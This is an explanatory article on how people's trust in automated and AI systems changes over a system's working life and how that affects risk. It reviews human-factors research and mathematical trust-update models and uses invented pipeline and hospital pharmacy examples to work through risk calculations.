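# How trust in an automated system changes during its working life, and how that changes risk

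## What trust, reliance and risk mean over a system's working life

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will help them reach a goal in a situation where its failure could harm them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have investigated it for decades in cockpits, process plants, ships and cars. Trust affects safety because it influences how closely people check the system and whether they step in when it goes wrong. It also changes with experience. A system that fails as often in its fifth year as in its first can still become more or less dangerous because the people who work with it have changed what they do.

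In an invented example, Ruth works nights in the control room of an oil pipeline. A warning system built on a machine-learning model reads the pressure and flow sensors along the line and sounds an alarm when the readings resemble a leak. No alarm means the model has found nothing resembling a leak. Ruth can also check the raw pressure curves herself, which takes her about five minutes.

On her first night with the system, Ruth checks the curves every hour. She has had half a day of training and has never seen the system catch a leak. A year later it has caught four, and she knows of none that it missed. She now checks the curves once a shift, and on busy nights not at all. Then the system misses a slow leak, which a farmer finds in the morning. For the next month Ruth goes back to hourly checks, and twice she shuts down a section of pipe that turns out to be sound. She has settled at three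 checks a night by the time the vendor installs a new version of the model. She stays at three because the screen looks the same, although nobody in the control room knows yet which leaks the new version tends to miss.

Suppose the old model missed one leak in a hundred throughout its use. Its failure rate stayed the same, but the missed-failure probability changed. This is the chance that Ruth does not catch a system failure in time, given that one occurs. It was low in the first week, high after a year and low again after the farmer's call. The renewed vigilance also led to two unnecessary shutdowns. Each was a needless override, meaning that a person rejected or replaced a correct output.

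### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed competing definitions of trust and found that authors used the word for an attitude, an intention or a behaviour. They chose to define it as an attitude. They drew on the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust therefore comes after what a person believes about the system and before what they intend to do with it. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of this sequence, which can mean using the system, accepting its output, or leaving it unchecked. It comes in degrees, so Ruth relies on the warning system more when she makes one check a night than when she makes eight.

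Some definitions draw the line elsewhere. Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, define trust as the user's "epistemic state", which is closer to belief. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define it as a willingness to be vulnerable, which is closer to intention, and Lee and See call this the most widely used definition. Either is workable. Equating trust with behaviour is worse, because every drop in checking would then count as a rise in trust, even if the operator was simply tired.

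People sometimes rely on a system they distrust or leave one they trust unused, so a usage log alone isn't enough to judge their trust. Suppose a pump fails on the night after the farmer's call. Ruth's trust in the leak warnings is at its lowest, but she has six other alarms to deal with and no time to check the system, so she relies on it until morning. Her colleague on the day shift has an automatic shutdown sequence that he trusts but never uses, because setting it up takes longer than closing the valves by hand. Lee and See identify both obstacles, lack of time and effort that outweighs the benefit. They also identify the influence of self-confidence: operators who have little trust in the machine and a high opinion of their own skill tend to take manual control. In a study they cite of a car navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar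 city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

### Calibration, and why both sides of it move

Reliability is the share of tasks that a system performs correctly under stated conditions. A model that catches 99 of 100 large leaks in summer may catch far fewer small ones in January. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the system's reliability. A person over-trusts a system when they trust it more than its reliability warrants, and under-trusts it, which Lee and See call distrust, when they trust it less than that. Walker et al. (2023) point out that a system that never failed would always deserve trust, but that complex systems cannot reach 100% reliability. Well-calibrated trust in a real system is therefore less than complete.

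A person's trust can be about right on average and still be of little use. Lee and See call one such defect poor resolution, meaning that large differences in what the system can do produce only small differences in trust. Another is low specificity. Trust has functional specificity when a person trusts some parts of a system more than others, as when Ruth trusts the model on sudden ruptures and doubts it on slow seepage. It has temporal specificity when it changes as the system's capability changes. An operator whose trust reflects only the long-run average will trust the system too much on the night a sensor ices over.

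Measuring the match is harder than defining it, because a trust questionnaire gives a rating from 1 to 7 and a reliability test gives a percentage. Liebherr and colleagues list three ways to do it. Researchers can compare the trust of groups who use better and worse systems, correlate changes in trust with changes in the system, or measure how far people depart from an ideal pattern of use. Comparing groups is the easiest and most common method, but it can miss excessive trust, because people may correctly trust the better system more and still trust both too much.

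Liebherr and colleagues observe that a system's trustworthiness, meaning how well it meets its users' requirements in a given scenario, also changes over its life as the system is modified and repaired and its sensors age. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) similarly notes that the output of AI-enabled systems, meaning any that contain or rely on an AI component, is rarely fully accurate, and that the accuracy often changes during the life cycle. Ruth's trust could therefore become miscalibrated even if it stayed the same.

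### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does and has done, including its reliability and predictability. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. The four leaks the model caught give Ruth evidence of its performance. She would understand some of its process if an engineer explained that it compares pressure at neighbouring stations, and so has trouble with leaks too slow to open a gap between their readings. She knows its purpose from the vendor's statement that the product exists to find ruptures in crude-oil lines.

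Trust that rests on several of these grounds tends to be robust, while trust that rests on only one can be volatile. Lee and See carry this pattern over from research on trust between people, and it fits the pipeline well. After a quiet year, nearly all of Ruth's trust rests on performance, so one missed leak threatens all of it. If she had known that the system had trouble with slow leaks, the same miss would have matched what she already believed, and she would have had a reason to check for seepage without changing how she responded to rupture alarms.

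Hoff and Bashir (2015) divide trust differently, into three layers drawn from a review of 127 experimental studies. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, whatever the system. Situational trust depends on the circumstances of the moment. Learned trust comes from experience of the system. Its initial part forms before use, from reputation or training, and its dynamic part changes during use.

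The learned layer of trust changes most in operation. Disposition changes slowly, though not quite as slowly as the word "trait" suggests. Lee and See report that people's scores on Rotter's scale of trust in other people correlated at 0.56 with their scores seven months later. Disposition matters most while a situation is ambiguous and less as a relationship goes on. People disposed to trust automation also don't necessarily check it less. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, people whose questionnaire answers marked them as complacent about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the supposedly warier participants caught 18.7%. Situational trust can swing widely within a shift as the workload changes, but these swings are temporary, whereas what a person learns from the system's successes and failures carries over to the next shift. Learned trust can also change fast. *Toward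 quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) followed 75 people through 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated adviser, and found that the adviser's failures changed their trust more than its successes did. These findings don't show how much of the change in trust belongs to each layer, and Poornikoo, Gyldensten and colleagues (2025) complain that much of the research still treats trust as static.

Learned trust also affects the evidence it is based on. People check a trusted system less, so they see fewer of its faults, and their trust can keep growing even when the system occasionally fails. Ruth's "year without a miss" was a year in which she noticed no misses, and by the end of it she was hardly checking. Distrust can also sustain itself. Lee and See give the example of automation that controls a pump. Once operators have switched to manual control, they can no longer watch the automation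 work, which may be why their trust does not fully recover when its reliability improves.

### Misuse, disuse and complacency

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's terms for the two ways reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Over-trust makes misuse more likely and under-trust makes disuse more likely, but many other factors also affect reliance. As an example of disuse, Lee and See describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

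False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignored how rare the dangerous condition is. In an invented example, a pipeline leaks on one night in a thousand, and its warning system sounds on 99% of the nights with a leak and only 1% of the nights without one. Over a thousand nights, the system produces about one true alarm and ten nuisance alerts (warnings given when no action is needed). An operator who concludes that the alarm is usually wrong is right, but may still ignore the one alarm that matters. Parasuraman and Riley also put part of the blame on designers and managers, using "abuse" to mean automating a job without due regard for how that affects the people who do the rest of it.

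Complacency means checking an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes call for. Checking takes time away from other work, and Lee and See cite an argument by Moray that operators who watch a reliable system only occasionally may be rightly balancing the time monitoring takes against the probability of failure. Ruth's drop from eight checks a night to one isn't enough to show complacency. We would also need to know how often the model fails, how much oil escapes in an hour and what she would otherwise have done with her five minutes.

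### Other reasons for checking less

Checking can fall while trust in the model stays the same. Ruth, for example, may be too tired at five in the morning to make a check that she would have made at ten the night before. Conversely, a routine of three checks a night can continue out of habit after the judgement behind it has changed, which may partly explain what happened after the software update.

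The evidence for workload is better, but hard to interpret. In experiments that Lee and See review, people who had several tasks besides monitoring a highly reliable system became worse at detecting its failures, while people who only monitored it detected almost all of them. The result held for experienced pilots and for infrequent faults. Lee and See link it to over-trust, but people with several tasks also have less attention for each, and would miss more failures even if their trust had not changed. Telling these explanations apart requires a separate measure of trust.

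Loss of skill affects reliance indirectly, by lowering self-confidence. An operator who has not read a pressure curve for a year reads it more slowly and with less assurance, and people with low self-confidence tend to leave the work to the automation. She may therefore rely on the machine more even if her trust in it has not changed. In one flight-simulator study, handing a monitoring task back to people for ten minutes substantially improved their later detection of automation failures. Practice could explain the improvement, but so could a fresh look at the task or somewhat lower trust in the automation.

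Trust attaches to particular equipment, which can help distinguish its effects from those of fatigue. Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. So if Ruth checks the leak model less often but still reads her tank levels every hour, trust is a plausible cause. If she does fewer checks of every kind towards dawn, fatigue is more likely. The cause matters because a display of the model's past errors might correct over-trust but would not help somebody who needs sleep.

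### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer forms a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

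In one possible triplet for the pipeline, the scenario (*s*) is that a slow leak starts, the model raises no alarm and Ruth does not look at the curves until morning. *p* is how often this happens, and *x* is the number of barrels that reach the river. Ruth's checking directly affects *p*. It also changes the relative probability of different scenarios, because a leak that she finds after one hour and a leak that a farmer finds after eight are listed separately, with different damage.

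Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "probability times consequence" and prefer "probability and consequence". Suppose under-trust leads to ten needless shutdowns a year at $20,000 each, which cost $200,000. If over-trust instead creates a one-in-fifty yearly chance of a $10 million spill, the expected cost is the same. Multiplying probability by consequence therefore doesn't distinguish a nuisance from a disaster, and a change in trust may exchange one for the other.

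Kaplan and Garrick also count awareness of a hazard as a safeguard. A hole in the road around the corner is less of a risk to a driver who knows about it, and a slow leak is less of a risk to an operator who knows that the model tends to miss slow leaks. They conclude that risk is relative to the observer, since it depends on what a person knows. Aven (2010) later made this part of the description of risk by adding the background knowledge, including assumptions, on which the probabilities depend. This matters for a system in use because a safety assessment from the week of installation may assume hourly checks. If the checks are no longer hourly a year later, the probability based on that assumption is wrong, even though everything the assessment says about the software is still correct.

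### Four stages of a working life

A system's working life runs from its introduction to its retirement, and the grounds for trust differ from stage to stage.

When a system is introduced, it has no record of performance, so trust depends on its purpose and reputation. Lee and See cite an experiment in which operators read a description of what the automation was for and started out with high faith in it. In another study, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. High expectations can also be risky, because people who expect perfection may abandon a system when they discover that it is good but not perfect.

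Routine use supplies the missing record, at least to operators who look at it. It can also widen differences in trust between operators. Lee and See describe how a small difference in initial trust may lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand. The first then gains experience with the automation and trusts it more, while the second does not. As a result, two people working the same shift with the same equipment can pose quite different risks.

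The third stage is failure and recovery. After an acute failure, such as a maintenance fault that somebody repairs, trust gradually declines and then gradually recovers. After a chronic failure, such as a software bug, trust keeps declining until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it. A fault's predictability matters as much as its size. A small fault with erratic results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. How long Ruth's trust takes to recover depends on whether anyone can tell her why the model missed the leak.

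The last stage is a change of system or setting, such as a new version of the model, different sensors, or a heavier grade of oil in the same pipe. The performance record now describes the old system or the old conditions, but the trust built on it remains. Kaplan and Garrick's list of scenarios includes a residual category for whatever the analysts have not thought of, and its probability should go up after an update. The stages can repeat or come out of order. If a vendor ships a new model every month, its users return to this stage every month. An operator who transfers in from another site is at the introduction stage, while Ruth, at the next desk, is in her second year of routine.

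## Mathematical models of how trust rises and falls

A mathematical model of trust represents a person's trust as a number, usually between 0 (none) and 1 (complete), with a rule for changing that number after each experience with the system. The rule specifies details that a statement like "trust recovers slowly after a failure" leaves out, such as how slowly it recovers and whether a tenth failure does as much damage as the first. An experiment can then show that the model is wrong. A good model would also let engineers estimate trust mostly from the system's record of successes and failures, since they can't stop a busy operator every few minutes for a questionnaire.

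### The first-order rule

The simplest rule moves trust part of the way towards the latest experience:

new trust = old trust + k × (experience − old trust)

The person's old trust is the expectation, and experience counts as 1 if the system did its job and 0 if it failed. After each event, trust moves toward the experience by a fraction k of the gap between them, so a larger k means the person learns faster. If Ruth trusts her leak model at 0.60 and her k is 0.1, a caught leak closes a tenth of the gap between 0.60 and 1, raising her trust to 0.64. Ten catches in a row from 0.60 raise it to 0.86, in shrinking steps as the gap narrows. A miss then lowers it by a tenth, to 0.77. Each new event also reduces the weight of earlier ones by a tenth, so a miss twenty events ago counts about an eighth as much as a fresh one.

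*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* recounts that Lee and Moray developed an autoregressive model of trust in 1992. Such a model calculates present trust partly from its previous value. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2025) uses the same idea. In that study, 16 people used a simulated self-driving car and, at intersections, rated their trust, the risk of an accident and their mental workload. Construction zones made parts of the route harder. In the model, a person's trust moves a fixed fraction of the way at each time step towards one level on ordinary road and another in construction zones. The fraction and both levels differ from person to person. The car never made an error, though participants weren't told this, so failures can't explain any of the changes in their trust.

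Jeevanandam and Jain also model how trust leads to reliance. Each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold. For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both determined whether they used the automation. Workload mattered for only one, probably because the drivers had no second task. With a threshold, a large change in trust may have no effect on safety while a small one has a big effect. Ruth's trust could fall from 0.95 to 0.75 without changing her rounds, but a further fall to 0.69 could double them. Drift-diffusion models instead treat the choice as noisy evidence building up until it reaches a bound. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted and checked each person's parameters on the same drive, so they showed that the equations can describe several of these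 drivers, which is easier than predicting what a driver will do next.

### Different rates for success and failure

Even with the same k for successes and failures, the first-order rule makes high trust fall faster than it rises. At a trust of 0.90, a success adds 0.01 and a failure subtracts 0.09, because trust has more room to fall than to rise. The finding that an adviser's failures changed people's trust more than its successes did may therefore mean that people weigh failures more heavily, or only that their trust was already above the midpoint. To tell which, researchers have to compare each change with the room trust had to move in that direction.

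If people do weigh failures more heavily, the rule needs two fractions, kₛ for successes and k_f for failures. Trust then hovers around the level at which gains and losses cancel out. For a system that succeeds on a share r of its tasks, that level is:

T = r·kₛ / (r·kₛ + (1 − r)·k_f)

If the two fractions are equal, T = r, so the person ends up well calibrated, provided we read trust and reliability on the same scale. If failures count three times as much as successes, trust in a system that is 90% reliable settles at only 0.75, and the person would under-trust it however long they used it.

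In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) fitted a switched linear model, which uses one equation for good performance and another for poor performance. Fifty-one participants supervised a simulated team of robots searching for 30 survivors while also doing subtraction problems. They could spread the robots out to cover ground faster or bunch them together to detect survivors more reliably. During the search, they reported each rise or fall in their trust in steps of five percentage points. The model's input is performance relative to expectation, which Williams and colleagues calculated as the recent rate of finding survivors minus a benchmark based on the whole session so far, so a team that has done well can still fall below expectation if it slows down.

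Williams and colleagues then sorted the participants into classes by how quickly their trust changed under each equation. The last two columns below, calculated from each class's average coefficients, show how much of the gap between current trust and its new level closes in one time step.

| Class | Share of participants | When performance is poor | When performance is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | 59.2% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
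| Pessimistic | 32.6% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Optimistic | 8.2% | 0.4% | 2.9% |

Pessimistic participants lost trust quickly and gained it slowly, and optimistic participants did the reverse. Ambivalent participants gained and lost trust at about the same speed, but a shortfall in performance affected their trust nearly three times as strongly as an equally large surplus.

The classes are rough. Their percentages match 29, 16 and 4 people out of 49, two fewer than took part, so the optimistic class probably contains only four people. In the pessimistic class, the fitted effect of performance is slightly negative under both equations, which would mean that finding survivors faster lowers these people's trust. That is hard to believe, and the fitted effect may reflect some other influence. The classes still helped with prediction. Williams and colleagues fitted their models on each person's first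 full session and tested them on the second, and the largest errors of the pessimistic and optimistic class models were smaller than those of models tailored to individuals. They attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions, so that the individual models were fitted to quirks that had gone by the second.

### Trust as a running count

Under the first-order rule, Ruth's thousandth night with the system can change her trust as much as her first, but most people's trust seems to settle over time. In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) designed a model to reflect three findings from earlier experiments: present trust depends on previous trust, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilises with repeated use of the same system.

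They started from the beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the curve narrows as a and b grow. Statisticians often use it to describe what somebody believes about an unknown success rate, adding 1 to a for each success and 1 to b for each failure. Guo and Yang kept the counting but let each person have their own weights:

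after a success, a increases by wₛ and b stays the same

after a failure, b increases by w_f and a stays the same

predicted trust = a / (a + b)

The model describes a person with four numbers: the starting values of a and b, which represent the person's initial attitude, and the two weights. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate these numbers from a few of the new user's trust ratings and the pattern among earlier users. The person's own reasoning need not follow Bayesian rules. For example, the model can describe someone who counts each failure three times and so estimates reliability incorrectly.

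A little algebra shows how this relates to the first-order rule. Write n for a + b and T for trust. A success then raises trust by

wₛ / (n + wₛ) × (1 − T)

and a failure lowers it by

w_f / (n + w_f) × T.

These are the same steps as in the two-rate rule, except that the fractions shrink with every event because n grows. Trust settles at a level given by the same formula, with wₛ and w_f in place of kₛ and k_f.

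In an invented example, a new user starts at a = 2 and b = 2, so trust, a/(a + b), is 0.50. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 3 to b. If the system fails on its first task, trust drops to 2/7, or 0.29. If it succeeds 20 times first, trust rises to 22/24, or 0.92, and a failure then lowers it only to 22/27, or 0.81. The early failure lowers trust by 0.21 and the late one by 0.10, even though trust was higher before the late one.

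### Slow to notice a decline

Shrinking adjustments to trust are sensible while the system's failure rate stays fixed, because after a thousand tasks one more result should hardly change anybody's estimate of that rate. These small adjustments become dangerous when the system deteriorates.

In this model, a long record of success slows the fall in trust when a system gets worse, so the most experienced person in a control room may be the worst placed to notice the change. A user with the weights from the example who has seen 297 successes in 300 tasks has a trust of 0.96. Suppose a sensor then degrades and the system succeeds on only 70% of its tasks. After 30 more tasks, nine of them failures, this user's trust is still 0.89. A new user who has seen only those 30 tasks has a trust of 0.44, almost exactly the level at which trust in such a system settles. The experienced user's trust takes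 nearly 200 tasks at the new failure rate to fall to 0.70.

A modeller could fix this by letting old evidence fade, for example by multiplying both a and b by 0.95 before each update. In a run of successes, a + b would then level off near 20 instead of growing without limit, and each new event would carry a fixed share of the weight. This makes the model behave more like the first-order rule. Guo and Yang's version does not let evidence fade, and they list its assumption of constant ability among its limitations.

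### The order of events

Because a and b are sums, the order of successes and failures does not affect trust. Ten successes and two failures, in any order, bring the new user to a = 12 and b = 8, a trust of 0.60.

The two-rate rule gives a very different answer. Starting from 0.50 with kₛ = 0.1 and k_f = 0.3, two failures followed by ten successes lead to a trust of 0.74. Ten successes followed by two failures lead to 0.40. Recent events affect trust the most under this rule, so early failures soon lose their influence. Experiments that vary when errors occur can therefore help decide between the two kinds of model.

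Outside the laboratory, the order of events can matter even if Guo and Yang's equations are right, because the total is the same only if the user sees all twelve events. A user whose trust falls below their threshold after two early failures may switch the system off and miss the ten successes, while a user who sees the failures last has already benefited from the successes.

### How well the count predicts

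Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in their pictures. The drones flagged threats with a reliability of 70%, 80% or 90%, and the participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the record of successes and failures, that person's first ten ratings, every tenth rating after that, and data from the other 38 participants. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 0.139 for OPTIMo, a model by Xu and Dudek that treats trust as a hidden quantity and infers it from the automation's performance and the person's behaviour.

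Guo and Yang gave all three models only the performance record, which was somewhat unfair to OPTIMo because it normally also uses the moments when a person intervenes. The new model was also less accurate when people rated their trust less often, with an error of 0.059 for a rating on every second trial and 0.085 for one on every 25th. Still, the result favours modelling trust with shrinking steps rather than fixed ones. In the individual plots, most participants' trust moved around early on and then levelled off, and the two older models could not reproduce this pattern with their linear updates.

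As expected, w_f was larger than w_s for most participants. Because the equations already account for how far trust can still rise or fall, this is better evidence of a real bias against failure than simply comparing the sizes of the rises and falls.

### Types of people and phases of trust

The model fits some people badly, which the average error doesn't show. Guo and Yang grouped participants by prediction error and average level of trust, and found three types. "Bayesian decision makers" behaved roughly as the equations predict, "oscillators" reported trust that swung up and down, and "disbelievers" reported low trust throughout. Four of the 39 participants gave ratings near the bottom of the scale almost every time. Large prediction errors are part of what defines the oscillators, so that label needs some caution. Some of them may have been responding consistently to things the model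 doesn't include, such as how hard a picture was to read.

In *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) showed people at home a recorded drive through ten intersections. At some intersections the car braked smoothly from more than 60 metres away, and at others it braked hard within 25 metres of the line. Viewers pressed the space bar when they would have taken over, and rated their trust after each intersection. Liu and colleagues inspected the ratings of 138 people and identified three phases. Trust rose gradually during the first smooth stops (trust-building), fell sharply at a rough one (error-awareness), and rose again during later smooth stops (trust-repair).

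On a route with two rough stops, the first lowered trust much more than the second, and trust rose more slowly during repair than it had at the beginning. The first-order rule predicts faster gains after a failure, because trust is then further from its maximum. Under Guo and Yang's rule, a success raises the new user's trust in the example from 0.50 to 0.60, but the same success straight after a failure adds slightly less, 0.09. The ratings fit these shrinking steps better. Liu and colleagues attribute the slow repair to viewers having learned that the automation makes mistakes, which is compatible with Guo and Yang's rule.

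Liu and colleagues then clustered the viewers into two groups. The 102 "confident" viewers started with more trust and lost it more slowly, while the 36 "skeptical" ones started with less and lost it faster. In the beta model, the groups differ in their starting values and probably in the weight they give to failure. Predicting each group with its own linear model cut the error by 31% compared with one model for everybody, while splitting people by age, gender or driving style changed it by about 5% at most. This comparison is biased toward clustering because they formed the groups from the same trust ratings that the models then predicted, an advantage that age and gender did not have.

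Sorting people after the fact is of limited use to an employer who wants to know on the first day whether a new operator will be a disbeliever. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) proposed looking for links between a person's type and traits such as neuroticism or a general tendency to trust automation. Researchers have since surveyed people on 28 dimensions of personality, mood and expectation before an experiment, and found Guo and Yang's three types again. The types differed in seven characteristics: masculinity, positive affect, extraversion, neuroticism, intellect, performance expectancy and high expectations. Testing 28 dimensions at the usual 5% threshold would produce one or two differences by chance, so some of the seven are probably real, but it is hard to say which. The researchers also built a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no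 questions, to predict a person's type from the survey. The tree would need a trial on new people doing a real job before anyone used it to assign staff.

It is unclear whether people fall into distinct types. Williams and colleagues found three classes, Guo and Yang found three different ones, and Liu and colleagues found two. A clustering algorithm returns groups even when people vary smoothly, and the groups depend on which features the researchers choose. None of the three studies has shown that a person who is skeptical about a car would also be skeptical about a drone.

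### A model fitted over several weeks

These experiments each lasted about an hour or less. *A Predictive Model of Human Trust Evolution Over Time in AI-Based Recommendations* (Fer, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) followed 53 people through repeated trials over several weeks. The participants searched images with the help of an AI system's recommendations, and some feedback on their results was delayed, as it often is at work.

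Fer and colleagues used machine learning to model trust instead of specifying a rule themselves. They chose ten predictors, mostly related to delayed feedback, and compared six kinds of regression model. A decision tree did best, accounting for 64.9% of the variation in trust ratings not used to train it. This rose to 69.9% when they replaced some of the predictors with running totals to include past outcomes, and to 70.4% when they removed weak predictors.

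The running totals play much the same role as a and b in the beta model, so a different method on a longer timescale also suggests that both accumulated experience and the latest result matter. However, the gain was only five percentage points, and nearly a third of the variation remained unexplained. A decision tree may predict ratings well within the range of its data, but it is harder to reason about than an equation and gives no formula for where trust will settle if the system's reliability changes.

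### What is missing from the equations

Guo and Yang assume that the person learns at once whether the system succeeded. This is often false in a control room, and the resulting error can be large. If a system is 90% reliable and its user gives failures three times the weight of successes, trust settles at 0.75 when the user notices every failure. If they notice one failure in three and count the others as successes, it settles at 0.91, and if they notice one in ten, at 0.97. The same user can thus end up under-trusting the system, roughly calibrated or over-trusting it, depending on how many failures they notice. Because noticing failures depends on checking, a model for a real workplace would also have to include the effect of trust on checking.

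The basic models also leave out the influence of colleagues, which *TIP* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) adds. When a colleague reports more trust in a system than you have, your a goes up in proportion to the difference and to how much you trust the colleague. When they report less, your b goes up in the same way. If Ruth trusts a new system at 0.50 and a colleague she trusts at 0.80 rates it at 0.90, her trust moves some way towards his before she has used the system. Guo and colleagues tested this by having 15 pairs of people work with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%, and exchange trust ratings after each of 15 sessions. Including the colleague's reports cut the model's typical error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. Some improvement was inevitable, because the larger model has two extra parameters for each person and drone, and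 Guo and colleagues measured its error on the same ratings they had used to set those parameters. The model also assumes that people report their trust honestly and as a single number, whereas operators are more likely to hear a story about a time the system failed.

Software updates break the assumption that a system's ability stays constant. A modeller could shrink a and b on the day of an update to represent a user becoming less sure, but this would misdescribe users who hadn't noticed the change, and there may be many of them. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) points out that many lay users may not fully understand what an AI model can do, let alone what an update has altered. One of its two studies examined users who did not know that the face-recognition model had changed in a tool they used to identify people in historical photographs.

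A more basic difficulty with years of use is deciding what counts as an event. Each of the 100 trials in the drone experiment had a clear result, but in Ruth's first year with the leak model, it caught four leaks and nothing happened on hundreds of nights. With the starting values and weights from the earlier example, counting each of 365 quiet nights as a success puts her trust at 0.99, and the model's failure to catch the slow leak that the farmer found lowers it by less than 0.01. Counting only the four catches puts her trust at 0.75, and the same miss lowers it to 0.55. Ruth went back to hourly checks for a month after the miss, which seems to fit the second calculation much better. But her checks had dropped over the year from one an hour to one a shift, and four catches seem too few to explain that. The equations also change trust only when an event occurs, so they would predict no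 change over three months of leave.

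## How risk calculations can include changing trust

Trust matters in a risk calculation only if it changes one of the numbers used. The update rules described above predict a person's trust from a system's record. A safety assessor also needs to know how many failures a person with that level of trust will miss, how many correct outputs they will reject, and how often they will use the system.

### The basic formula

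For a system that produces one output per use, the expected harm per use is:

H = f × m × C + (1 − f) × o × K

Here f is the failure rate, m is the missed-failure probability and C is the harm from a failure that nobody catches in time. The chance that the person overrides an output, given that it is correct, is o, and K is the harm from a needless override. Multiplying H by the number of uses a day, N, gives the expected harm per day.

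Trust has its most direct effect on m, which has two parts:

m = 1 − c × s

Let c be the share of failed outputs that the person checks, and s the share of those checks that reveal the failure. Someone who checks 90% of failed outputs and spots the fault in 90% of the ones they check will miss 19% of failures. If they check only half and spot faults at the same rate, they will miss 55%. Growing trust mainly lowers c, while skill, fatigue and screen design mainly affect s. Researchers have measured a similar decline in how often programmers catch dangerous commands.

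The other terms depend on trust too. A person who trusts the system more overrides fewer correct outputs, so o falls, and uses it more often, so N rises. C can rise because people check less often and so find failures later. f can change even if the software doesn't, because people may give the system harder work once they trust it.

An assessor has to estimate m from failures, not just from a log of how often people check. A user who checks the half of outputs that look odd may catch most of the failures, while one who checks half at random may catch fewer.

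### A year of use and an update

In an invented example, a hospital pharmacist named Omar uses an AI system that reads scanned prescriptions and enters the drug and dose. He can compare each entry with the scan before he approves it. Over the first year, the vendor improves the system and Omar checks less. Then an update brings back the original failure rate, but Omar has not heard about it and still checks as little as he did just before the update.

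| | Month 1 | Month 12 | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Share of failures that Omar misses | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Uncaught failures per use | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Uses a day | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Uncaught failures a day | 0.4 | 1.2 | 4.8 |

By month 12 the system fails a quarter as often, but Omar misses four times as large a share of its failures, so the risk per use is the same as at the start. The hospital now puts three times as many prescriptions through the system, so it has three times as many uncaught errors a day.

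After the update, the vendor could truthfully say that the system is as reliable as the one the hospital approved, but Omar now catches 20% of its failures, down from 80% at the time of approval. Uncaught errors are four times as common per use as in month 1 and twelve times as common per day. If he had gone back to checking as he did in month 1 on the day of the update, there would have been 1.2 uncaught errors a day instead of 4.8.

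Yearly averages can hide these changes. The average failure rate for months 1 and 12 is 1.25%, and the average share of failures Omar missed is 50%. Multiplying them gives a missed-failure rate of 0.625%, but the true rate was 0.4% in both months because Omar missed the largest share of failures when the system failed least often. If the system had instead got worse as he relaxed, with failures rising from 0.5% to 2% as his misses rose from 20% to 80%, the averages would be the same but the true rate would average 0.85%. The assessor therefore has to multiply within each period before averaging.

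### When more trust means less risk

So far the example leaves out needless overrides. Suppose Omar rejects 10% of correct entries in month 1 and 1% by month 12, usually by phoning a doctor about a dose that turns out to be right. A needless override costs $20 in staff time. An uncaught error costs $500 on average, since most wrong doses do little harm and a few do a great deal.

The harm per use in month 1 is then $2.00 from uncaught errors plus $1.96 from needless overrides, or $3.96 in total. In month 12 it is $2.00 plus $0.20, or $2.20. Some of that improvement came from the vendor lowering the failure rate. If Omar had kept his month 1 habits at the month 12 failure rate of 0.5%, the harm would have been $2.49. His growing trust therefore reduced the harm by $0.29 per use, even though he missed four times as many errors as he would have with his earlier habits.

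More trust reduces expected harm as long as

f × (rise in m) × C < (1 − f) × (fall in o) × K

With these figures, Omar's relaxed and cautious habits cost the same at a failure rate of about 0.6%. The relaxed habits were slightly better at 0.5%, but at 2%, after the update, they cost $8.20 per use, compared with $3.96 for the cautious ones. If an uncaught error cost $5,000, the break-even rate would drop to about 0.06%, and he should never have relaxed as much as he did. How much trust a system deserves depends on the costs of both kinds of mistake as well as on its reliability. Counting the time Omar spends on checks would raise the break-even rate.

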